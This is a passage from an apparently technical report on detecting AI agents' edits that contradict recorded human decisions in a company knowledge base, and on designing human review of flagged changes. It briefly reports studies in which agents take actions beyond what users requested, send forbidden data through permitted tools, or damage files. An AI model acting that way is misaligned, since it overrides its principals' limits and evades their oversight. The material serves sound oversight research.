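| Later date | From June 2026 on, reported revenue no longer excludes refunds. | Find out who decided this |
| Different subject | Sales commissions depend on invoices before refunds. | Accept it |
| Combined conflict | The monthly report takes its revenue figure from the billing system. | Flag it if, according to another entry, the billing system doesn't deduct refunds |

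An edit can contradict a decision without using a negative word, and a program that looks for words like "not" will miss it. For example, "Reported revenue is the total of all invoices" contradicts a decision to deduct refunds, even though it doesn't mention them. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark on outdated memories, calls this an implicit conflict, in which two statements give incompatible values for the same attribute without explicit negation.

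The sentence about online orders is true under the finance lead's rule, which covers all orders. It is harmless as an additional note, but if it replaced the rule, refunds from shops would count as revenue again. The program therefore has to check whether a new sentence is added to the old one or replaces it.

A later date is the hardest case to judge from the text. The finance lead may have changed her mind, or someone may have written down a plan that she never approved. The program has to check the author's authority in the entry's provenance record, but many memory systems check only the date. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a system that archives the older of two conflicting memories. The paper's example comes from MemoryAgentBench, where the newest statement counts as correct even if it is false. The expected answer is that Nobuhiro Watsuki, a Japanese manga artist, is famous for the American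 cartoon *The Fairly OddParents*.

*Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) compares scores on the "conflict resolution" part of MemoryAgentBench with those of a simple program that learns nothing and keeps the last entry for each fact. The paper treats the questions largely as a test of tracking the latest entry, so a high score isn't evidence that a system protects human decisions.

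Combined conflicts are hard to detect because neither entry about the billing system mentions the refund rule. According to *Memanto*, every method tested in MemoryAgentBench failed on conflicts that require several facts. Some of these failures may come from flaws in the benchmark, since *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* identifies questions whose expected answer doesn't follow from the latest entries. Still, a company shouldn't assume its detector will find combined conflicts.

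Memory systems also have trouble telling simpler relations apart. Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (*Beyond Downstream QA*, 2026) wrote 30 invented histories of changing facts and had language models turn them into 147 emails, meeting notes and other documents. They then inspected the memory of a typical system after each document. For every change, the system should have done one of five things: create a fact, update it, reinforce it, supersede it or record a conflict. It took the correct action only 20% of the time, the same rate as random guessing. The score covers the whole system, so some of the errors may have arisen when it extracted or retrieved facts.

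Asking questions about the finished memory would not have revealed this. The system's scores for correct answers and correct memory contents differed by an average of 16 percentage points. A capable model can give the right answer from a faulty memory, and a correct memory doesn't help if the search misses the relevant entry.

### Three methods of comparison

The most predictable method is to store each decision in fields and compare their values with the edit's. The refund rule could have the subject "reported revenue", the property "refunds", the value "excluded" and the start date January 2026. If an edit sets the value to "included" for February 2026, a program can detect the conflict without an LLM and will get the same result every time. But the sales department's guide is ordinary prose, so an LLM first has to fill in the fields, and any mistake it makes carries over into the comparison.

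Rules can also settle a conflict once the program has found it. *From Code to Requirements* (Agrawal, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that recover business rules from undocumented software. Within a run, the agents look up stored results by identity rather than by similarity. When sources disagree, test evidence overrides documentation, and people decide only the conflicts that need a business judgment. In one example, a description of the software treated every unlocked item as eligible, but a test rejected items locked to another provider, and the system kept the test's version.

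This order of precedence makes sense for finding out what software does, but it could be wrong for the refund rule, which determines what the software *should* do. If a programmer forgot to deduct refunds and wrote a test that checks for the wrong total, the test would take precedence over the finance lead's decision.

*Data Agents Need a Map* (Koutras, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes automatic conflict checks for a "semantic atlas", a stored description of many datasets that agents consult and extend. A program would flag two columns that share most of their values but have unrelated types, or columns of the same type whose values never overlap. The flag wouldn't show which item is wrong, or whether any is. In New York's open data, for instance, two columns of school codes may have no values in common because they cover different boroughs. Agents would examine where the conflicting items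 came from and propose a correction, and people would decide the cases that the data can't resolve.

The paper, from November 2026, doesn't evaluate these checks. In a trial of other parts of the atlas, an agent read 21% to 31% fewer tokens with the atlas than without it, and answered about as accurately. Which conflicts to check, and how much evidence a correction needs, remain open questions.

A company could check its numbers in a similar way. If a draft report shows the full invoice total as revenue in a month with refunds, it breaks the refund rule, whichever page led to the error. This check would catch the combined conflict over the billing system, but only once someone had prepared a report.

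Rules based on wording do poorly on ordinary text. The checker in *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) counts the words two statements share and looks for negations. It was right on all 20 claims in a test, but the contradictions followed patterns built into the checker, and Raja doesn't count the result as evidence. The checker returned "unverifiable" for most text from real physics textbooks.

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text supports another, contradicts it, or does neither. These labels don't fully match the relations in the table above. For example, the refund rule supports the sentence about online orders, so an NLI model would label the pair "supports" even if an edit were about to replace the rule with that sentence. A model that compares only two texts at a time will also miss combined conflicts.

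Semnani and colleagues tested three systems on WikiCollide, their collection of 955 Wikipedia facts that people had labelled as consistent or contradicted. The first, an NLI pipeline, uses GPT-4o to compare a fact with each retrieved passage separately. The second gives GPT-4o all the passages in a single call. The third, CLAIRE, is an agent that takes up to ten steps and uses what it has found to choose its next search. It can also request an explanation of an unfamiliar term or the difference between two people with the same name.

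Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen contradicted fact than to a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing would give 50%. The table compares these results with Raja's and with those from Su, Bakhtin and colleagues' (2026) test on recorded software decisions, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*.

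| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words and negations | Physics textbooks (Raja, July 2026) | "Unverifiable" on most text |
| NLI, with an LLM comparing one passage at a time | 478 Wikipedia facts (Semnani and colleagues, September 2025) | AUROC 72.2% |
| LLM judging all passages in one call | The same 478 facts | AUROC 73.0% |
| LLM agent that searches repeatedly | The same 478 facts | AUROC 75.1% |
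| LLM judging whether code follows a decision | 305 software decisions (Su and colleagues, February 2026) | 57 of 65 violations found, with 4 false alarms |

The three Wikipedia results are close enough that chance may explain their order. CLAIRE classified 69.3% of the facts correctly, while labeling every fact consistent would have been correct for 59%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. The NLI pipeline used GPT-4o, so the results don't show how well a small model trained for NLI would perform.

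Many of the false alarms came from ignoring context. Some systems confused people or things with the same name, and CLAIRE flagged rounded figures, statements about different periods, and cases where two people held different beliefs. All of these errors could happen on the revenue page. "Revenue" means one thing in finance and another in sales, the figures for 2025 follow an older rule, and a page may say that the sales team *wants* to count refunds without claiming that the company does.

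The test by Su and colleagues is closer to the refund rule because it concerns decisions that people made. Many software teams keep *architectural decision records*, short documents that explain how they chose to build a system. The researchers collected 980 of these records from 109 projects and had Marco-o1, a small open model, judge whether the code followed each decision. Three other small models then checked its answers. The table's figures are for Marco-o1 and are derived from the paper's reported precision and recall. Qwen3, one of the checking models, found 60 of the 65 violations but raised 10 false alarms.

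These results may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy. The experts chose the correct labels while reviewing the models' answers, which could have influenced them. The violation label also covered cases in which the code merely contained no sign of the decision. The researchers examined 92 decisions that models had misjudged and attributed 45% of the cases to misreading the decision's logic or wording, often when it had several conditions. Another 28% involved information that the code didn't contain. The refund rule has a start date and an exception, so models could misread it in the same way.

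*BlindToChange* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, WikiContradict, in which models rarely mentioned that the passages they were given contradicted each other. The maintenance agent may likewise read both definitions of revenue and continue without comment. A separate program should therefore ask a model directly whether the edit contradicts the decision, with the decision's full scope and dates in the prompt.

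### When the search misses the decision

A program can't detect a conflict with a decision that its search didn't find. If the search finds the right decision for 80% of contradictory edits, and the comparison then recognizes 90% of those conflicts, the program catches only 72%. The search can miss a decision when the edit uses different words. For example, a guide that uses "turnover" for revenue and "credit notes" for refunds shares hardly any words with the finance lead's rule. Filters can also cause misses. Memanto compares a new memory only with existing ones of the same type, so if it stored her rule as a decision and the guide's definition as a fact, it would never compare them.

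Su and colleagues' strong result on software decisions doesn't cover violations outside the code the models were given. The models received the five code snippets most similar to each decision, and the experts judged the answers from the same input, so a violation elsewhere in the code would not have counted as a miss.

Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, tested agents that had to find contradictions on their own. They had GPT-5.6 rewrite passages in the documentation of 16 software projects so that each collection contained 20 contradictions. For example, according to one original passage, a membership test works whenever the program can compute the answer, but according to the rewritten passage, it always causes an error. In the harder version of the task, each collection had 40 contradictory passages and 280 unrelated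 ones.

In one test, a single agent running Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6% of the contradictions, while eight agents that shared their findings in a searchable store found 57.5%. The researchers didn't penalize wrong reports, so these results don't show how many false alarms the agents raised.

Checking one edit should be much easier than checking all 320 passages against each other, which form 51,040 pairs, any of which could contain a contradiction. A company with 400 decisions has to compare each new claim with only those 400. If each decision were as long as the refund rule, all 400 would take up about 36,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 tokens, so the program could put them all in the prompt without a search. At 1,000 edits a week, this would use about 9 million tokens a week. The model might still overlook a rule in a list this long, so the company should plant contradictions to test whether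 it does.

A company with too many decisions to fit in one prompt can improve its search by having a model reorder the retrieved passages by relevance. When Semnani and colleagues did this, AUROC rose by 2.0 points for the single-call system and 2.8 for CLAIRE. Retrieving more passages made a difference of at most 3%. For combined conflicts, the program may have to search repeatedly, because it can't search for the entry about the billing system's totals until it has found that the report draws on the billing system.

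People also need help finding contradictions. Semnani and colleagues observed that people are good at judging whether two pages contradict each other, but slow to find the page that conflicts with the one they are reading. In a study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with the group's detection tool, CLAIRE, than with search engines and other tools of their choice.

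*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) shows how to measure search failures separately. Its benchmark compares a complete memory system with a model that receives the relevant evidence directly. A tester can do the same with 100 planted contradictions. If the program catches 90 when the right decision is in the prompt but only 65 when it has to search, better search could recover up to 25. The program should also record "no decision found" separately from "no conflict", since the search may have missed a relevant decision.

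### Grading the chain of sources

So far, the program has compared the content of two statements. Raja's framework also assesses how reliable the sources are. It adapts a method that Muslim scholars developed to evaluate hadith, statements attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. Scholars required each statement to come with its *isnad*, the complete chain of people who had transmitted it, and they graded the reliability of every transmitter, a discipline called *rijal*. They examined the content separately, since reliable people can pass on a mistake.

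In the Isnad-Rijal framework, transmitters include documents, extraction programs, language models and people. The sales department's definition might pass from the guide through a PDF reader to the maintenance agent. Each of the three is graded reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, or is not yet graded, and its grade can differ between subject areas. A new model version starts without a grade. The chain gets the grade of its weakest link, and a missing link makes it weak. An independent chain that carries the same claim can raise the grade, but not if the two chains share a source or a model family.

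The program then combines the chain's grade with the verdict on the content:

| Chain | Content agrees | Content contradicts | Program can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: complete, with only reliable links | Use the claim | Send to a person | Use with a caveat |
| Good: complete, but with a middling or ungraded link | Use with a caveat and look for support | Hold for review | Hold for review |
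| Weak: has a weak or missing link | Hold and look for support | Quarantine | Hold for review |
| Rejected: has a link known to be unreliable | Reject | Reject | Reject |

If the guide, the PDF reader and the agent are all reliable, the contradiction with the refund rule goes to a person. If the agent runs on a new model that nobody has graded, the claim waits in the review queue. The new definition doesn't take effect in either case just because it is more recent, so the framework would protect the finance lead's decision. A person still has to settle the conflict, because the grades measure reliability, not authority.

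However, the protection depends on the content check. If the checker can't tell whether the guide contradicts the rule, and the chain is sound, the program uses the guide's definition with a caveat. Raja's checker might well miss the contradiction, because the two definitions of revenue have few words in common. A company that adopts the framework should hold any claim on the same subject as a human decision until the check is conclusive.

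Reviewers might receive contradictions in which neither statement is wrong. In Raja's case study, a prototype found 19 contradictions in physics textbooks. People confirmed them all, but none was an error in the textbooks. For example, momentum is mass times velocity in classical mechanics, while a photon's momentum is Planck's constant divided by its wavelength. Each formula is correct in its own field, so the reviewer's task is to state on each page where its formula applies. The finance lead could do the same with the two definitions of revenue. Nobody knows how many contradictions the prototype missed, and other researchers can't repeat the test because the prototype is proprietary.

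The main evaluation tested the framework on damaged text rather than conflicting decisions. Raja extracted 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and simulated four programs that introduced errors, such as swapped digits or dropped negations, at rates between 1% and 18%. Of the 14,001 claims used for evaluation, the framework quarantined 4,057 because they had passed through a program it had graded as rejected. It learned appropriate grades for three of the four programs. The fourth had the highest error rate but had handled too few claims in any subject area to receive a grade.

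The framework released no damaged claims, but in the main comparison it released only 4.8% of all claims. A baseline that released at least 20% had errors in 15% to 16% of its claims. This doesn't show that the framework is better, since any system can avoid errors by withholding nearly everything, and Raja calls the comparison inconclusive. The framework released so few claims because its weak content checker marked most of them "unverifiable", which sent them to review. The evaluation supports the grading of chains but doesn't show that the framework can detect a contradiction like the one on the revenue page.

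### How many flags are right

Even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct flags. In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 edits a week, and 20 of them contradict a human decision. The detector catches 90% of the contradictions (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 edits. It therefore catches 18 contradictions, misses 2 and raises 49 false alarms, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

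If *c* is the share of edits that contradict a decision, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)*f*). The table shows weekly averages when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Assumption | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% |
| Recall of 99% | 19.8 | 0.2 | 49 | 29% |
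| False alarm rate of 1% | 18 | 2 | 9.8 | 65% |
| 40 contradictions a week | 36 | 4 | 48 | 43% |
| 5 contradictions a week | 4.5 | 0.5 | 49.8 | 8% |
| Search finds 80% of the relevant decisions | 14.4 | 5.6 | 49 | 23% |

Better recall hardly changes the share of flags that are correct, because recall affects only the 20 edits that contradict a decision, while the false alarm rate applies to the other 980. The share falls as the agent improves. If the agent contradicts only 5 decisions a week, 92% of the flags are false alarms.

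The share of flags that are right depends on how common conflicts are. In the test on software decisions, Marco-o1 found 57 of 65 violations and raised 4 false alarms on the other 240 decisions, so 93% of its flags were right. But violations made up 21% of that sample. If only 20 of 1,000 edits contradicted a decision, about 52% of its flags would be right at the same recall and false alarm rate.

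CLAIRE's results show that the false alarm rate also depends on which facts are checked. When Semnani and colleagues ran it on 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, it flagged 44, and people confirmed 23. The 21 false alarms are about 3% of the other 677 facts. On WikiCollide, its published scores imply a false alarm rate of about 42%, because the researchers had chosen facts that seemed contradictory. Edits about revenue are more like the WikiCollide facts, since they share a subject and vocabulary with the finance lead's rule. A company should measure the false alarm rate on such edits separately, because the average over all edits would be much lower.

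Splitting edits into claims can raise the false-alarm rate further. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless *claims* and its errors are independent, a harmless edit with ten claims has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>).

If a detector scores each edit, the company can choose how high the score must be to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more contradictions but also raises more false alarms. Adjusting the threshold is useful only if the model's scores are spread across the whole range. Given the same instructions as GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini put nearly all its scores close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold would have changed little.

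A second check can also reduce false alarms. If it confirms 95% of the correct flags in the original example and removes 80% of the false alarms, about 17 correct flags and 10 false alarms remain, and 64% of the flags are right. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes from the first. In the tests by Su and colleagues, Qwen3's answers overlapped with Marco-o1's by 94%, perhaps partly because Qwen3 had seen Marco-o1's answer before answering. The second model should therefore judge each edit without seeing the first model's verdict.

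Misses add up as well. At two a week, about 100 contradictory edits a year would pass without a flag.

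## Reviewing the flagged changes

A steward now has to judge the 67 flags from the weekly example, of which 18 are correct and 49 are false alarms. The refund rule stays in place only if the finance lead recognizes that the sales department's definition was correctly flagged.

### What the steward should see

For the refund rule, the screen could show the following:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Current wording | Reported revenue excludes refunds from January 2026 on; earlier reports keep their figures. |
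| Who decided it, and why | The finance lead, on 14 January 2026, because the company's loan agreement defines revenue net of refunds |
| Proposed wording | Reported revenue is the total of all invoices. |
| Evidence | One sentence from the sales department's onboarding guide, with a link to the page |
| What else would change | The next report to the bank would show €100,000 instead of €92,000 |

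The provenance record and the agent's proposal supply the first four items. To supply the last item, a program has to find the reports and pages that use the rule. This is worth the effort because two short definitions of revenue can both look harmless until someone compares the figures they produce.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a screen helps. Each of 80 volunteers approved or refused 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains. Each volunteer saw one of four screens.

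| Screen | Wrong requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of organizing it around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the last screen reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

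The last screen quotes the user's restriction word for word, shows exactly what the agent is about to do, describes the combined effect in one statement, and links that statement to the recorded events behind it. It leaves the decision to the reviewer. It was no better than the log at revealing violations that depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with either screen. The conflict over the billing system, where neither entry mentions the refund rule, is this kind of violation.

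Many existing approval prompts show far less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and linked 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A notice that the agent proposes to change one line of the revenue page would be just as uninformative.

### Five possible rulings

"Approve" and "reject" are too few options for the steward, because both definitions of revenue may be correct.

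| Ruling | When it is appropriate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The guide's author didn't know the rule or had no authority to change it | The rule stays and the agent's edit is dropped |
| Replace | The finance lead now wants refunds to count as revenue | Her new decision supersedes the old one |
| Narrow | The rule covers cases she never meant to include | She limits it, for example to reports that leave the company |
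| Keep both, with scopes | Each definition is right for its own purpose | The refund rule applies to reports, and the guide's definition applies to commissions |
| Ask the original decider | The steward didn't make the decision and can't tell what it was meant to cover | The rule stays in force until the decider answers |

The finance lead would probably keep both. The agent's page, "How we calculate revenue", begins with "Revenue is the total of all invoices". She would change this to "For commissions, revenue is the total of all invoices" and release the page.

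Suppose she is on leave and a deputy is acting as steward. Because she recorded the reason for her rule, he can read it and check the loan agreement himself. Without a recorded reason, he would have to ask her, and the rule should stay in force until she replies, however long that takes. If the program approved any proposal that nobody had answered within a week, it could reverse her rule just because she was on holiday.

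The program also has to store the ruling, or the agent may reread the guide the next night and raise the same flag. The program can save the ruling with hashes of the refund rule and the guide's sentence, and suppress identical flags until one of the two texts changes.

### Contestable governance

Akhtar and Freeman propose a more elaborate review, which they call contestable governance. Their concern is that an approval with a single click leaves no record of what the reviewer checked. In their design, the steward can challenge each argument behind a proposal, and the system stores those challenges. They set seven requirements:

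| | Requirement | Applied to the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Proposals cite the data and documents they rely on | The agent links to the sentence in the guide |
| R2 | A reviewer can contest a proposal before it takes effect | The finance lead can object before the page changes |
| R3 | Each decision names the agent, model version and reviewer involved | The record names the maintenance agent, its model and the finance lead |
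| R4 | History is append-only | The agent's rejected proposal stays on file |
| R5 | One query returns a decision's whole history | An auditor gets the guide, the proposal and the ruling together |
| R6 | Verified decisions pass a gate before they become precedent | Her ruling doesn't influence other cases automatically |
| R7 | The system stores reviewers' interventions as measurable data | The company can count how often she overrules the agent |

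The full review has four phases:

1. *Data analysis.* An analyser lists the possible answers and gathers documents, glossary entries and similar past decisions.
2. *Multi-agent argumentation.* Specialist agents write arguments for or against each answer. Every argument has a source and a base score between 0 and 1.
3. *Human contestation.* The steward accepts, rejects, modifies or adds arguments, and a program recalculates the scores after each change.
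4. *Selection and storage.* The program selects the answer with the highest score, another component writes an explanation, and the system stores the whole case. Nothing takes effect until the steward has finished the review.

Clear cases get a shorter review without the arguments. In a hypothetical building with 247 sensor and control points to classify, 229 would get this shorter review, though a person would still have to check each one.

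The score of an argument depends on the other arguments about the same answer. Arguments on the same side support each other, and arguments on opposite sides attack each other. An argument's strength *f* starts at its base score τ, and the program updates all strengths at once:

new *f* = sig(τ + 0.3 × sum of its supporters' strengths − 0.3 × sum of its attackers' strengths)

Here sig(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*u*</sup>), which keeps every result between 0 and 1. After ten updates, the program calculates an answer's *margin* by adding up the strengths of the arguments for it and subtracting the strengths of those against it.

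Akhtar and Freeman work through an invented warranty claim for an air-handling unit, where the fault may be a drifting sensor or a loose damper linkage. Three arguments favor the sensor: a fault code (base score 0.70), a past sensor replacement (0.65) and a service bulletin about sensor drift (0.80). Two arguments count against it, each with a base score of 0.75: the damper did not respond to commands, and the bulletin doesn't cover this unit's serial number. In the first update, the fault code starts from its base score of 0.70. Its two supporters add 0.3 × 1.45 = 0.435, and its two attackers subtract 0.3 × 1.50 = 0.45. The result is 0.685, which the function sig converts to a strength of 0.665. By the tenth update, the strength has risen to 0.683. The sensor's margin is then 0.907, against 0.839 for the linkage, so the program would choose the sensor. The steward rejects the bulletin because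 it doesn't apply to this unit, and adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor did not fix the fault. The sensor's margin drops to −1.016, so the program would now choose the linkage.

These scores are only an illustration. Akhtar and Freeman chose the base scores themselves and state that the results are neither calibrated confidence values nor measured accuracy. They have not measured whether the review improves decisions or how much work it creates.

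The scoring also favors the side with more arguments. An argument without supporters or attackers ends up between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score. Suppose three documents repeat the sales department's definition, and each counts as an argument for replacing the refund rule, with a base score of 0.7. The only argument against is the finance lead's decision. Even if her decision has the maximum base score of 1, replacement gets a margin of about 1.6, while the old rule, with her decision as its only support, can't score more than 0.73. Akhtar and Freeman warn that several arguments from one source can inflate a margin. Human decisions also involve authority, and no number of documents gives the sales department authority over reported revenue. The arguments can help the finance lead think, but her ruling has to override the score.

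The stored case contains the margins before and after the review and a numbered list of the steward's actions. Each entry in the list gives her identity and a reason, such as "B1 excludes serial suffix 2407" for the rejected bulletin. Each argument has its own record. Rejected arguments stay on record with their earlier strength, and modified ones keep their original text. A shared identifier links all the records. A company can use these data to find out which agent's arguments its stewards reject most often.

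A decision can then become a *precedent*, which the analyser retrieves in similar cases. Only a verified decision can be promoted, and the system records who promoted it. A reviewer can later demote a precedent, which flags the decisions that relied on it for review. These safeguards matter because one mistaken ruling could affect many later decisions. For example, if the finance lead's ruling on commissions became a precedent, an agent might apply it to sales forecasts that she never considered.

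Much of this is still a proposal. The published program runs the full review on a single sensor with synthetic data. If someone edits an argument twice, the program overwrites it, which breaks the append-only requirement. The program also doesn't yet turn verified decisions into precedents.

### Plant Memory and RAID

Two other systems require less work per decision. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) extracts facts about equipment failures from a factory's maintenance records. Each fact has a confidence score and starts as "proposed". Technicians verify, correct or reject the facts in a queue, which shows the least certain first, with the words each fact came from. They can also verify all facts above a chosen confidence level at once, and the system logs this. Fixed rules extract most of the facts, and an LLM gives a second reading. If the two disagree, the system keeps the rules' answer but lowers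 its confidence by 0.15, which moves the fact up the queue. AI agents that use the system can only propose facts.

Sorting by confidence is sensible for extracted facts but would be dangerous for the refund rule. The guide defines revenue in plain words, so an agent could be very confident it has read the definition correctly. Its proposal would then go to the end of the queue, where the finance lead might approve it in bulk. A knowledge base should put conflicts with human decisions at the top, whatever the agent's confidence, and sort them by how much harm a wrong change would do.

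High confidence also doesn't protect against errors in the source. After a simulated review verified every fact taken from a structured column, Raj tested the system on 28 questions about synthetic data. The system got five wrong. In two of these cases, the causes that staff had typed into the column were misleading, so the simulated review had presumably verified false entries. Raj has not studied how real technicians use the queue. The program also has no login, so it can't confirm who verified a fact.

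*Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RAID, a system developed at Bosch that spreads a single correction to related entries. It is designed for dictionaries of coded names, in which one symbol can occur in many entries. When an expert corrects an entry, an agent infers what she meant and proposes a new definition of the symbol. Once she approves it, the agent searches for other entries that contain the symbol and drafts new descriptions, which she can accept, reject or edit. Each step stays locked until she approves the one before.

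The researchers tested this on a public list of drug names, with 240 simulated corrections that affected 2,744 entries. The agent classified 239 of the 240 correctly and found every entry it should have changed. But six corrections also retrieved 139 unrelated entries, because one drug's name was part of another's. A correction to tretinoin, for example, also retrieved entries for isotretinoin. The agent then rewrote 115 descriptions that had been correct.

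A ruling on "revenue" could spread to "deferred revenue" in the same way, though deferred revenue is money the company has received but not yet earned. The expert is supposed to catch such mistakes before approving the changes, but four Bosch specialists who tried the system found reviewing them one by one slow. They also worried about how far a change would reach, since the screen showed only a list and a count of the affected entries. The finance lead should therefore see every entry that her ruling on a flag would change before she applies it.

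### Approval without checking

All these designs assume that the steward checks what she approves. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who had error-free advice available. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points.

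Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Reviewers also miss some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures from company reports. The figures were labelled as AI suggestions, though the researchers had prepared them. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions. The conflict on the revenue page is about definitions,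 so it may be harder to notice.

Some studies find much less automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support. They abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice in 38 of them, about 7%, and corrected their own mistake in another 29. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point and from the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found weaker effects, or none, in studies where specialists did realistic work.

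A finance lead reviewing a change to her own rule is a specialist with something at stake, so she should do better than a volunteer. A deputy judging a rule he didn't write is at greater risk of approving a bad change. The finance lead may also make the opposite mistake and reject a good update because it came from an AI.

Asking people for permission doesn't guarantee protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 35 first set rules for types of action, such as spending money, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 excessive actions this group faced, 148 went through, 133 of them with the person's approval. Other users stop reviewing actions altogether. In 80 of the 290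 reports of damaged files, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, in some cases because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on how to reduce overreliance on AI advice. People rely less on the advice when they must decide before seeing it. Explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it if they make the answer easy to check. The review screen could therefore show the finance lead both wordings and the evidence, and hide the agent's recommendation until she has chosen a ruling.

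Warnings on individual cases may help as well. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one worked.

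In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference, but participants who had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. A review screen that accepts a proposal with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it would create a similar incentive to approve. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort.

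### How bulk approval creates false labels

Suppose 60 of the agent's edits are waiting for review, and the finance lead selects them all and clicks "approve". The server takes her identity from the login, computes a hash for each entry and records her as the verifier. All 60 entries now count as human-verified, although she may have read none of them. The login and hashes are genuine, and a digital signature would be genuine too, so no later check can detect whether she read the entries.

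If human-verified entries are protected, the label also prevents the agent from correcting any mistakes among the 60 by itself. If one of the edits reversed the refund rule, the record would name the finance lead as the person who changed it. Later agents would treat the sales department's definition as her decision and flag any attempt to restore the old one.

A company can prevent this by separating permission from verification. A bulk approval lets the edits take effect but gives them a status such as "accepted in a batch", which doesn't protect them. Only entries that she has opened and confirmed one by one become human-verified. The server should also exclude from bulk approval any edit that conflicts with a protected entry. If a batch turns out to contain errors, the company can use Plant Memory's log to find every entry in it.

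Reading a sample reveals less about a large batch than people may expect. If 30 randomly chosen entries contain no errors, the rule of three implies only that the batch's error rate is probably below 10%. Only the 30 entries the reviewer has read can get the label.

### How much review a steward can do

If each flag takes four minutes, reviewing the week's 67 flags takes about four and a half hours. If the stewards have only three hours a week between them, they can review 45 flags, and the other 22 stay in the queue, which grows to 286 after 13 weeks.

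They could also work faster. Volunteers using the best screen in the study by Hossain and colleagues took a median of 33 seconds per request. At that pace, 67 flags would take about 37 minutes. But those volunteers approved 24.2% of the wrong requests. At that rate, about 4 of the 18 real contradictions would take effect each week, in addition to the 2 the detector misses. The stewards would also reject about 7 of the 49 harmless edits. With the plainest prompt, about 10 contradictions would get through.

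Software companies already face this problem with *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

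The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though He and colleagues caution that the measure misses many defects. The same measure would be even weaker evidence about the quality of changes to a knowledge base. A faulty program may crash, but a reversed refund rule produces a report that looks normal, so people may not notice the change and undo it.

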